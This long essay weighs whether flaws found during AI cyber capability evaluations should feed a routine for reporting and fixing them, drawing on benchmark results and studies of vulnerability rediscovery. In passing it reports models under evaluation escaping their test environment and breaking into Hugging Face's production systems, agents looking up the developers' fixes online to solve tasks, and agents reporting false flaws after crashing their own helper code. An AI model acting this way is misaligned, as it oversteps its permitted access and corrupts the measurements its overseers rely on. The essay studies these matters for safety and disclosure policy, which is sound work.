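# Should AI capability evaluations that find real software flaws feed a routine for getting them fixed?

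## Capability evaluations, the repair of software flaws, and the argument in six premises

A cyber capability evaluation tests an AI model's ability to find or exploit flaws in software. The companies that build large AI models run these tests, usually before release, and so do outside firms and government institutes that work with them. Many established tests use planted flaws or old ones that were repaired long ago. But models now also find unreported flaws in current software, sometimes when nobody meant them to. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for major developers, describes how a system the firm had built for another purpose found three such flaws.

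An evaluator who finds a real software flaw while testing an AI model's capabilities has learned something the software's maintainers need to know. Reporting the flaw seems the obvious thing to do, but it is less obvious whether evaluators should make reporting and repair a regular part of their work. Doing so might overwhelm open-source maintainers (often volunteers), give attackers useful hints, or make it seem normal to test AI models on other people's systems.

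### What an evaluation measures and decides

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, give an idea of the range of capability evaluations. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the firm's results on three sets of tasks. The first set had exercises with a single objective, such as examining code for a flaw or avoiding detection by monitoring tools, and the model solved all 22 of the medium and hard ones at least once. The second required whole operations with many stages, and the model completed 7 of 11. For the third, FrontierCyber, Irregular used ordinary phones, databases and server software, left their defenses in place and planted no flaws. The model solved 19 of those 197 challenges.

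Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the evaluation design. For each challenge, the evaluators fix the system, the goal and the model's starting position, but let the model choose how to reach the goal. They hide a secret value that the model can obtain only by reaching the goal, so obtaining it proves that the model succeeded. The products are real, but Irregular runs its own copies for the test, so none is a live target, meaning a running system with real users or data.

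Evaluators have moved to real software for two reasons. Models now score so high on many older tests that the scores no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Published flaws may also appear in a model's training data, so a correct answer could come from memory. OpenAI ran into both problems with Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI then tested it on 20 more recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Although this test was also built entirely from known flaws, Astra found and used two that nobody had reported.

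Evaluators usually run these tests with some safeguards off. Developers train their models to refuse many requests for help with attacks, and they add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests. Evaluators cannot judge a model's ability from a refusal, though, and people do find ways around safeguards. So OpenAI (2026) leaves out its production classifiers to estimate the most a model could do. A result obtained this way does not show what a customer could get from the released product, and Irregular gives this caution about its own figures.

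The result informs decisions about developing and deploying the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimize the risk from a model that reaches the "High" threshold before deploying it. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model can do such work across many hardened systems without human guidance, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

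On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, because it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to offer the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first. A US executive order, summarized in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), similarly calls for a classified benchmarking process to identify "covered frontier models", without mandatory licensing.

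Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the International AI Safety Report that models are distinguishing tests from real use more often, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability.

None of these decisions requires repairing the flaws. An evaluator could write down "found two unknown flaws", delete the details, and still be able to classify the model, so the case for repair has to rest on other reasons.

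### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a software defect that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend to allow. CERT/CC, a coordination center that has handled such cases since 1988, divides the process into six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The people involved are the finder, the vendor or maintainer who can change the code, the deployers who run it, and sometimes a coordinator who helps the others contact each other.

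One flaw in the Firefox browser went through all of this in early 2026, beginning with an evaluation. Anthropic had noticed that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws. Anthropic then built a harder test from past Firefox flaws. The next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data, so Anthropic's researchers asked it to find new flaws in the current version of Firefox. After twenty minutes, it discovered and reported one in the browser's JavaScript engine.

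The next step was triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. One Anthropic researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues confirmed it. They then sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, a private report with a description of the flaw and a proposed repair. Mozilla had to do its own triage, because a vendor needs to verify outside reports itself. Mozilla writes in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* that the small test cases in the reports let its security team reproduce each problem quickly.

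Mozilla's engineers began adding fixes to the source code within hours. But a fix protects almost no users until it is included in a release, in this case Firefox 148 on February 24, and they install that release. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs a restart, while a company that runs a database on its own machines may first have to plan an interruption of service. Patch uptake is the share of installations that have applied a fix, as it grows over time.

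The last step is publication. An advisory, usually issued with the release, tells users that the flaw exists and that they should update. It often carries a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Full technical details may follow later. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch becomes available before publishing them, so that users have time to install it.

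Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw privately before telling the public. The time between the private report and publication is the disclosure window. Many finders set a deadline for it so that a vendor cannot delay indefinitely.

A flaw is called a zero-day while those who could fix it don't know about it, or while no fix exists. It becomes an N-day once it is public and a fix is available that only some users have installed. The period in which a fix exists but many systems lack it is called the "patch gap". The WannaCry attack of 2017 came during such a gap, 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because anyone can compare the software before and after the repair and see what changed.

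The boundary between the two is not always clear. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed a repair that developers had added to a program's public source code 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, and the model completed the challenge within five hours of the repair appearing. The release containing the repair came out four days later. During the test, the developers knew of the flaw and anyone could find it by reading the source code, but no official release fixed it yet. Irregular calls this an "ε-day".

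### Incidental reports, standing routines and deliberate searches

Discussions of AI and software flaws often run together three activities that raise different problems.

Evaluators sometimes report flaws that a test happened to find, as OpenAI is doing with Astra's two V8 flaws. Such findings are few and hard to predict, and the evaluator chose the software because it made a good test. Some evaluators plan for such findings in advance. ZeroPath's rule for its test CatastropheBench requires operators to treat any validated success as a live zero-day, which means stopping broad runs, restricting access to the evidence, reproducing the result and contacting the vendor first. This precaution is sensible but covers little of what happens after the vendor has the report.

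A patching routine is a standing arrangement for checking, reporting, fixing and following up on flaws. OpenAI published a policy for outgoing reports in June 2025, and its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicts that coordinated disclosure will become a necessary practice as models improve. Anthropic has the most visible routine. Its rules generally call for having a human researcher confirm each finding, clearly labeling reports that began with AI, and agreeing on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

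Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that only a small share of the findings from such a routine had been patched by November 2, 2026. By that date, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, more than half of them without that outside review. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched" as meaning that a fix has landed in the project, so the count does not measure how many users have the fix.

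Most of what enters that routine, however, comes from the third activity, searching for flaws for their own sake. The searcher picks software that matters and decides how much of it to scan. Irregular points out that such searches are a poor way to measure capability, since the results depend on timing, tools, the choice of system and luck. They are a better way to find many flaws, but the difficulty then shifts from finding flaws to handling them. Anthropic describes the bottleneck as the human capacity to triage and report flaws and to design and deploy patches.

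In the Firefox case, an evaluation led to large-scale bug reporting within weeks. Anthropic found a flaw during the evaluation and reported it. Mozilla then encouraged the team to send all its findings without validating each one, and Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs. A Mozilla employee told Axios that the organization mobilized much as it would for a security incident to handle the influx (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Mozilla had agreed to the volume and had enough engineers to handle it, but many open-source projects have only a few people.

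The proposal is a routine for patching the flaws that evaluations find. It does not require large-scale searching, so an objection about floods of reports applies only to the extent that evaluations themselves produce a flood or lead evaluators to search on that scale. Besides notifying the vendor, someone also has to confirm the flaw, find the right recipient for the report, help with the repair if the recipient cannot manage alone, and check whether the fix reaches users.

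Evaluators themselves have a small reason to delay reporting a flaw, because once it is public, they can no longer use it to test whether a model can discover something new.

Governments have started to build systems that could do some of this work. The same US order set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July 2026 as Gold Eagle. It would gather findings from government and industry, rank them and coordinate repairs. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. At launch, the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day.

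### The argument

The argument for connecting evaluations to a patching routine has six premises.

1. Evaluations find real flaws that nobody has reported. This fails if most findings are false alarms, duplicates or defects too minor to matter.
2. Other people would find a fair share of the same flaws and use them. This fails if the flaws would otherwise have lain undiscovered until the software went out of use.
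3. Reports can reach the right people before word leaks. This fails if nobody answers for the software, or if too many people learn of the flaw before a fix exists.
4. The recipients can check and fix what they receive, and someone pays for the work. This fails if reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, or if each party leaves the bill to another.
5. Users install the fixes before attackers strike. This fails if attackers can work back from a fix to the flaw while many systems still lack it.
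6. The routine does not make unauthorized testing more common. This fails if the credit for finding real flaws draws evaluators toward systems they have no permission to test.

If all six premises hold, the routine prevents attacks with acceptable drawbacks, and evaluators should set it up. Each premise can be partly true, though, and the consequences differ depending on which one fails. If the first is false, the routine goes unused and wastes a little money, but if the fourth is false, it does harm, because maintainers spend their hours on other reports while a serious one waits. Delay can undermine the third premise. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with domestic and foreign partners, warns that attackers may find a flaw independently during a long period of secrecy,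 and that leaks become more likely as more parties take part.

The second and fifth premises have to be judged together, since a fix protects those who install it and advertises the flaw to everyone else. Suppose that without a report attackers would find and use a certain flaw with probability *p*. Suppose also that once a fix is out, they work back from it to the flaw with probability *q*, at a time when a share *u* of installations still lacks the fix. If the harm is proportional to the number of exposed installations, reporting reduces expected harm only when

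*p* > *q* × *u*.

If *p* is 10%, *q* is 50% and *u* is 30%, silence does less harm than reporting, 0.10 against 0.15. Halving *u* reverses the result, because the harm from reporting drops to 0.075. These numbers are made up, and the calculation omits a good deal, such as the chance of a leak before the fix is ready. It also holds *p* fixed, though wider access to better models would presumably raise it. Still, someone who thinks that rediscovery is rare and that users patch slowly has a coherent reason to oppose the routine, even while granting that every flaw in it is real.

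The sixth premise concerns the conduct of evaluators, and good results under the other five cannot make up for a failure here. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had unintentionally been able to leave their test environment and had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had gained internet access through a previously unknown flaw, which OpenAI later reported to the vendor. The report was useful, but it did not make the break-in authorized. Anthropic limits its disclosure program to open-source software, which anyone can copy and test on their own machine, and closed-source software it is authorized to examine. Evaluators who keep to such a limit could well satisfy the premise, but it is harder to see how they could if they accepted every real flaw without checking which systems the model had entered to find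 it.

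## How evaluations turn up flaws nobody had reported

A test built from old, repaired flaws can uncover unreported ones, as the first premise requires, even though every task has a known answer. An agent (a model that can run programs and react to the results) sometimes breaks the software in a different way from the one its task describes.

### Aiming at an old flaw and hitting a new one

For *CyberGym* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues collected 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, they gave agents a short description and the source code from before the repair, and asked for an input that would trigger it. They compiled the programs with sanitizers, checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. An attempt succeeded if its input crashed the version from before the repair but not the version from after it.

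Some inputs crashed the program both before and after the repair. Either the repair was incomplete or the agent had triggered a different flaw. A large program has many defects and the description covers only one, so an agent that keeps feeding odd inputs to the surrounding code will sometimes hit another. These attempts still count as failures under the grading rule.

Wang and colleagues went back through the failures and found 759 crashes in repaired versions of programs, across 60 projects. They tried the same inputs on the newest versions, and 35 still caused a crash. After they traced the causes by hand and removed duplicates, nine flaws remained that nobody had reported. These had been in the code for at least 969 days on average, even though the projects take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source programs with random inputs to find such flaws. The team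 also identified 18 incomplete repairs, one of which affected a program's latest version.

They then set aside the old flaws and asked two OpenAI models to look for any flaw in the current versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found seven and the newer GPT-5 found 22, with four in common, so the search added 25 flaws to the earlier nine, for a total of 34. But the 25 came from a deliberate search, so nine is the better figure for what the benchmark turned up by accident. Those nine came from eleven models attempting 1,507 tasks each. The models were weak by today's standards, and the best solved only about a fifth of the tasks. A stronger model could find more flaws by accident because it gets deeper into the code, or fewer because it hits the intended flaw more often.

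*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made such accidents easier to notice. The team took 344 old flaws from V8, SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and the Linux kernel. They told the agent which source files to read, what type of flaw to look for and what error to expect, but did not describe the flaw itself. Agents given so little information have to invent their own inputs, and some of these trigger a different flaw. The team ran each input on the flawed version, the repaired version and the newest version. A crash on the newest version might come from a flaw that nobody had fixed yet.

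Six combinations of model and agent software found three flaws in this way. Two were new flaws in V8, and the third, in SpiderMonkey, had already been reported. OpenAI's Astra found its two unreported V8 flaws in much the same way.

Crashes reveal only some flaws. If a home-automation app accepts a false location from another app on the same phone, nothing crashes, but the front door may unlock. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOBILECYBENCH*, therefore wrote 495 "probes" for 13 open-source Android applications. After an attack, each probe checks whether one security rule still holds, for instance that only the Home Assistant app may report where its owner's phone is. Because the probe tests a rule, it can detect a flaw that nobody knew about when the team wrote the probe. One agent broke the Home Assistant rule through a flaw that now has a CVE number and a fix.

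Building and running this benchmark turned up 23 unreported flaws. The team says some of them surfaced before the scored runs, while people were reading source code, writing probes and trying out agents. The benchmark's 24 reference flaws are these 23 and one that had been public since 2023, and agents reached 19 of the 24 in the scored runs. So current models can find most of these flaws, regardless of who found them first.

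Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, deliberately included previously unknown flaws in their test. Of the 110 flaws in their 15 web applications, 18 were zero-days, which they reported to the developers before including them. Agents also found valid flaws that were not on the list. Some were public flaws that the team had not labeled, but others were new, including one in ComfyUI, a widely used program for running AI-generation workflows.

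Irregular came across three flaws while adding more realistic software to its tests. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting source code, and one was in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. The firm worked with the maintainers on fixes.

Here is what had become of these flaws when the testers published, leaving out AgentCyberRange, whose new finds have no published total:

| Evaluation | Unreported flaws | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
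|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Wang and colleagues | 34 | at least 10 | 10 |
| SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MobileCybench, Zhang and colleagues | 23 | 12 | 7 |
| Tests by Irregular | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Together that makes 62 flaws, of which maintainers had confirmed at least 27 and fixed 22.

### What the counts can show

Most of the 35 flaws without a recorded confirmation are probably real, because the testers started from inputs or attacks that visibly broke something and then checked the cause. False alarms are still possible. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a flawed helper program, crashes it, and reports a flaw in the software under test. A careless grader would accept the report, but a tester who reruns the input on a clean copy of the software should catch most mistakes of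 this kind.

It is harder to say how much the flaws matter. Google fixed both V8 flaws but paid for only one, $20,000 for a flaw that broke through a barrier meant to contain memory errors. One of the flaws from MobileCybench earned $567. CyberGym's sanitizers detect that a program has misused memory, but an attacker may or may not be able to exploit the error. Knowing how much harm a patching routine would prevent requires the severity of each flaw, not just a count.

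The counts also don't give a rate that applies to other software, because the testers chose their targets for convenience. Wang and colleagues kept to memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, because sanitizers can detect these errors automatically. Zhang and colleagues needed open-source applications that they could run themselves. With the same model, a team testing little-known web applications will presumably find more flaws than a team testing V8, which Google and many bounty hunters have searched for years.

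The result also depends on what the testers can detect. MobileCybench included general checks for crashes, leaked secrets and altered records, but none of these registered a successful attack. Probes written for each particular application detected every success, and writing and reviewing them took about 30 hours per application.

Grading against a fixed list of known flaws also hides new ones. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Test* that nobody can list all the flaws in a program, so a score based on the known ones is biased, and an agent gets no credit for finding a different genuine flaw. AgentCyberRange has this limitation because its grading software compares the web address in the agent's attack with that of the listed flaw. Liu and colleagues therefore had to check other finds by hand and exclude them from the score.

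Such rules can reject even attacks on the intended flaw. Lee and colleagues applied a strict version of the before-and-after rule to their own results, and it rejected 204 of the 464 successes they had confirmed by manual review. In some of these cases the repaired version had ended with a harmless error, and in others the old repair had left a related crash possible. The best model, GPT-5.5, was affected most, losing 56 of its 106 successes on Linux. A looser rule that accepts any crash of the flawed version counts too many successes. It gave the same model 58 on V8, when the correct count was 49.

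This matters for a patching routine because unreported flaws tend to end up among the failed attempts, and an evaluator who keeps only the score will lose them. Checking the failures need not take long. When Wang and colleagues reran their 759 inputs on the newest versions, that step alone removed 95% of them before anyone had to trace a cause. Of Lee and colleagues' 3,486 rejected inputs, only 132 had caused a genuine crash in the flawed version. Evaluators could add a rerun on the newest version to most crash-based tests with little extra work.

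Evaluations find real, unreported flaws, some of them serious, so the first premise holds in a modest form. The accidental finds range from one or two to a couple of dozen at most, while Anthropic's deliberate scanning produced tens of thousands of candidate flaws. The older counts may understate what current models would find.

### Flaws as secret test items

One objection to reporting flaws is that it makes the evaluation less useful. Once a fix and an advisory are public, the flaw loses most of its value as a test item, because models trained later may remember the answer. Abdelnabi and colleagues observe that security benchmarks "decay as fast as vulnerabilities are disclosed and patched."

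Even a model trained before publication can look up the answer online. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, agents had internet access, and some opened the developers' fix for the flaw they were supposed to find. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs and 106 in the final, offline runs. The team also tightened the grading between the two, so internet access may not explain the whole difference.

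An unreported flaw has neither problem. Nobody has published the answer, so a model that finds the flaw has probably worked it out. An evaluator who reports it loses an unusually clean test item, while the software's users get the benefit. One could even defend secrecy on grounds of public safety, because if a few hidden flaws allow a much better estimate of what a model can do, keeping them hidden might prevent more harm than fixing them would.

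That defense works only if the flaw stays secret for a useful length of time and is hard to replace, and both conditions are doubtful.

Each test exposes the flaw to another model and can leave a log containing a working attack, which is why Zhang and colleagues withhold their run logs. A hidden flaw helps evaluators tell models apart only while some models fail to find it. Once most models succeed, the evaluator learns little from the test, and anyone with access to one of those models may be able to find the flaw too. An evaluator who waited until then to report it would have left users exposed while the danger grew.

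Reporting a flaw doesn't immediately spoil it as a test item, because the first report is private. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested agents on unpatched flaws that they had disclosed privately. Liu and colleagues held some flaws back until the developers had fixed them, then used them as tasks, since nobody had published a way to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues plan to release their remaining reference flaws as the fixes ship. All three teams get some use out of a flaw without hiding it from the people who can fix it. However, an evaluator who keeps testing during the disclosure window benefits slightly from every week the vendor delays a fix.

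As for replacing the flaw, evaluators have several ways to do it, each with a drawback.

Evaluators can plant flaws in copies of real software. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 tasks of this kind, 150 of them held out, with no published fix. Keeping the held-out tasks secret endangers nobody, because the planted flaws exist only in the test copies. Shi and colleagues object that artificial flaws are rarely as challenging for an agent as real ones. The benchmark may also be poor at distinguishing the strongest agents, since the best succeeds on 67% of tasks at the first try and the top four are within three percentage points.

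Evaluators can keep adding newly published flaws to their tests. Lee and colleagues designed a process that turns new reports into tasks, but the evaluator then has to cut off internet access and keep track of the dates of each model's training data.

Evaluators can also stop using individual flaws as test items. A MobileCybench probe remains usable after a flaw is fixed, because the rule it checks still applies and an agent may find another way to break it. In SWE-Test, agents must reach a specified point in a program's code, which requires much of the same skill but involves no secret flaw. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stand-in for the real task and stops short of building a full attack.

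Abdelnabi and colleagues discuss the more radical option of testing agents on systems in use. Such targets are always fresh, but the evaluator could damage them and could not repeat the test under the same conditions. They prefer to combine a stable set of tasks, for comparisons over time, with a changing set drawn from recent disclosures.

None of these replacements is perfect, and they make results harder to compare. If an evaluator swaps out the tasks between two models, a higher score for the second may only mean that the new tasks were easier. Unreported flaws in software as well defended as V8 are also hard to find, and a planted flaw in a small project is not an adequate substitute. But the models that make such evaluations necessary are also making new flaws easier to find, so any single flaw should become easier to replace. The conflict between fixing flaws and keeping tests comparable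 is a good reason to budget for new test items, but a weak reason to leave a known flaw in software that people use.

How often evaluators withhold the flaws they find is unclear. CyberGym and MobileCybench reported every new flaw they counted, but a team that withheld flaws would be unlikely to say so publicly.

### When finds become the goal

Evaluators could also make the opposite mistake and favor finding flaws over measuring the model. A new zero-day may bring a CVE number, a bounty and publicity, none of which come from measuring a failure rate. An evaluator who wants more finds will choose software that few people have examined, run the agent until something breaks, and drop the targets where nothing does. These are sensible ways to search for flaws, but they leave failures out of the record, so the results are a poor measure of the model.

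There are mild signs of this in how researchers present their work. CyberGym's summary lists 34 zero-days as a result of the benchmark, although 25 of them came from the separate search. MobileCybench's count of 23 combines flaws found while building the test with flaws found while running it. Both teams explain this in full later, but a reader who ranked the benchmarks or the models by these totals would learn very little.

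Finding a flaw also shows only that a model succeeded once. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on their web applications. It found 31 of the 110 listed flaws in at least one run but only 17 in more than one, and it averaged 16% per run. An evaluator who reported only the 31 finds would make the model look much more dependable than it is.

Still, the number of bugs a model finds has some value as a measure of capability. Shi and colleagues ran five models on 11 programs for 12 hours each, starting from inputs that 72 hours of automated testing had produced. The models found 13 distinct bugs in six programs, though the search also covered malfunctions that don't affect security. One model found seven, and the others found five, four, two and none. Ranking the models by how much additional code they reached gave the same order as ranking them by bug count, except that the second and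 third swapped places. With so few bugs, one lucky crash could have changed the ranking by bug count.

Shi and colleagues used the amount of code reached as the score and listed the bugs separately, and Liu and colleagues left flaws that weren't on their list out of the success rate. Before the scored runs, Zhang and colleagues decided which rules their probes would check. When they later edited five of the probes that had registered attacks, they logged the changes and rescored the saved attacks, and the total stayed the same. Evaluators who set their targets, time limits and grading rules in advance can report every new flaw to a maintainer without affecting the score. They would still be tempted to choose easier targets for the next test, and a patching routine that rewarded them by the number of flaws they reported would increase that temptation.

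## Whether someone else would have found the same flaw

Reporting a flaw prevents attacks only if someone would otherwise have found and exploited it. The second premise is that this is true of a fair share of the flaws that evaluations find. Security researchers argued about this long before AI models could find flaws, and the most careful case for doubting it dates from 2004.

### The case for leaving flaws alone

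In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla considered a well-meaning researcher who has found a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, no attacks follow. If an attacker finds it, a private phase begins, in which the attacker and perhaps a few associates can use it. Eventually a victim notices and the vendor releases a fix. This starts a public phase, in which every other attacker learns of the flaw while many machines still lack the fix. Reporting the flaw at once avoids the private phase but makes the public one certain.

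Let *p* be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently, *a* the cost of attacks in the private phase and *b* the cost in the public phase. Silence costs *p* × (*a* + *b*) on average and reporting costs *b*, so reporting is better only when

*p* × (*a* + *b*) > *b*.

The rule in the first section, *p* > *q* × *u*, makes the same comparison in terms of exposed machines. For reporting to reduce total damage, *p* has to exceed 91% if the private phase does a tenth as much damage as the public one, and 50% if the two do equal damage. Rescorla expected the private phase to do less damage, since few attackers know of the flaw and heavy use reveals it.

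To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. If a program has thousands of flaws and people find a few dozen, two people will rarely find the same one. The total number of flaws is unknown, but if finders were noticeably reducing it, new discoveries in a given version of a program should become rarer over time. Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems and found no reliable sign of one. Fitting a curve to all 1,391 flaws in the data did show a decline, with a half-life of about two and a half years, but Rescorla thought this overstated how fast the number of remaining flaws was shrinking.

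If the pool isn't shrinking, *p* is close to zero and reporting mostly creates attacks. If it is shrinking slowly, somebody will find every flaw eventually, but most people would rather suffer an attack later than now. Rescorla expressed this preference as a discount rate. At 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker costs at least 12% more than discovery by a researcher, and Rescorla doubted that it did.

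The 12% threshold depends on how long flaws stay hidden. Rescorla's fitted curve implies an average of about four years. If the average were six months, with the same discount rate, the threshold would drop to about 1.5%, which even a short private phase might exceed. So anyone who accepts Rescorla's reasoning should change their mind if rediscovery becomes fast enough.

Rescorla also allowed for exceptions. Reporting a flaw that attackers already use brings an immediate benefit. If a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it, the public phase may never begin, though this is rarely possible with open-source software.

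The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that flaws are found in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

### Counting rediscoveries

Andy Ozment took up the question a year later in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws credited to more than one finder, and used public reports and emails to check that the finders had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 had two or three independent finders. The true share was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and people had little reason to report a flaw once a fix was out.

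Ozment returned to the question of whether the pool of undiscovered flaws shrinks, this time with Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each flaw through the source code to the version that introduced it. Of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and Ozment and Schechter estimated with a statistical model that about two-thirds of the old flaws had been found. The pool was shrinking, but slowly, since the median old flaw took at least 2.6 years to be reported. They could not measure how hard people were looking, so part of the fall may reflect waning interest. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later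 extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both became less vulnerable.

A shrinking pool shows that *p* is above zero, but not how large it is. Two larger counts appeared in 2017. One was the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, for which Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained data on 207 flaws from a private group that developed ways to exploit them. Ablon's slides in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues) describe the group as a stand-in for a nation-state. On average, the flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years, and outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of them per year.

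In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined software projects' records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. At least two parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws overall, and the share varied widely between projects.

| Source of the flaws | Flaws | Counting period | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products, Ozment | 182 | Until the fix | 7.7% |
| Private stockpile, RAND | 207 | One year | 5.7% |
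| Chrome, Herr and colleagues | 1,798 | Until the fix | 10.8% |
| Firefox, Herr and colleagues | 472 | Until the fix | 14.0% |
| Android, Herr and colleagues | 352 | Until the fix | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, Herr and colleagues | 57 | Until the fix | 3.5% |

The estimates from RAND and from Herr and colleagues differ in large part because they cover different kinds of flaws. A group that develops attacks wants flaws that will last, so the ones it keeps are probably harder to find than most. Chrome and Android pay outsiders for reports, which draws many people with similar tools to the same code. Easier flaws also seem to be rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had been found more than once, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

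The two teams also counted different events. RAND recorded a collision when a flaw from the stockpile became public, so its figures would exclude a second government that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues recorded a collision when a vendor received two reports of the same flaw, and could see only reports that arrived before the fix. A project that takes months to release a fix will therefore show more duplicates than one that takes a week.

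Poor record-keeping also adds error. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Herr and colleagues had to recheck their Chrome data by hand after learning that Google's testing system had generated many of the duplicates automatically. Chrome's rate was 6.2% in the slides and 10.8% in the revised paper. With changes this large, it would be unwise to rely much on the difference between, say, Chrome and Firefox.

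Neither figure measures the chance that an attacker finds a flaw *and uses it*, which is what the premise depends on. A second report to Google proves that another person could find the flaw, but that person was trying to get it fixed. If the next finder would also have reported it, the evaluator's report only gets the flaw fixed sooner.

However, yearly rates understate the risk of never reporting a flaw, because the risk accumulates for as long as people use the software. CyberScoop reported RAND's collision rate as 0.87% over 90 days but 40% over 14 years. If every flaw faced the same 5.7% risk each year, the 14-year figure would be 56%. The reported figure may be lower because some flaws are much harder to find than others, as critics of Rescorla's random-order assumption would expect.

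### When models do the searching

All of these counts cover people searching with tools from 2017 or earlier. Ozment gave several reasons why such people find the same flaws: they use similar tools, they concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and when someone publicizes a new type of flaw, they all look for more examples. AI models make the first reason much stronger, because thousands of people can now use the same model to search the same code.

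Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that the company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic gives this as a reason for shortening its deadlines, but it doesn't publish a rate. It sees more AI-generated findings than almost anyone, so its impression deserves some weight, though less than a published rate would.

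Patrick Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* identifies several entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings where the fix appears to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer. If so, the maintainers had either found these flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else. In another case, the security firm AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. The ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws at the time, so several early fixes would be a large share, but Garrity did not establish how many were true rediscoveries.

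The number of people who can search for flaws has grown too. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Greg Otto (2026) describes finding a flaw in WPIDE, a plugin that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use to manage files and edit code. Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, used two free models to find the flaw, test it and submit a report in six hours. The flaw could let an attacker make unwanted changes to a site through a logged-in administrator's browser. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it now has a CVE number.

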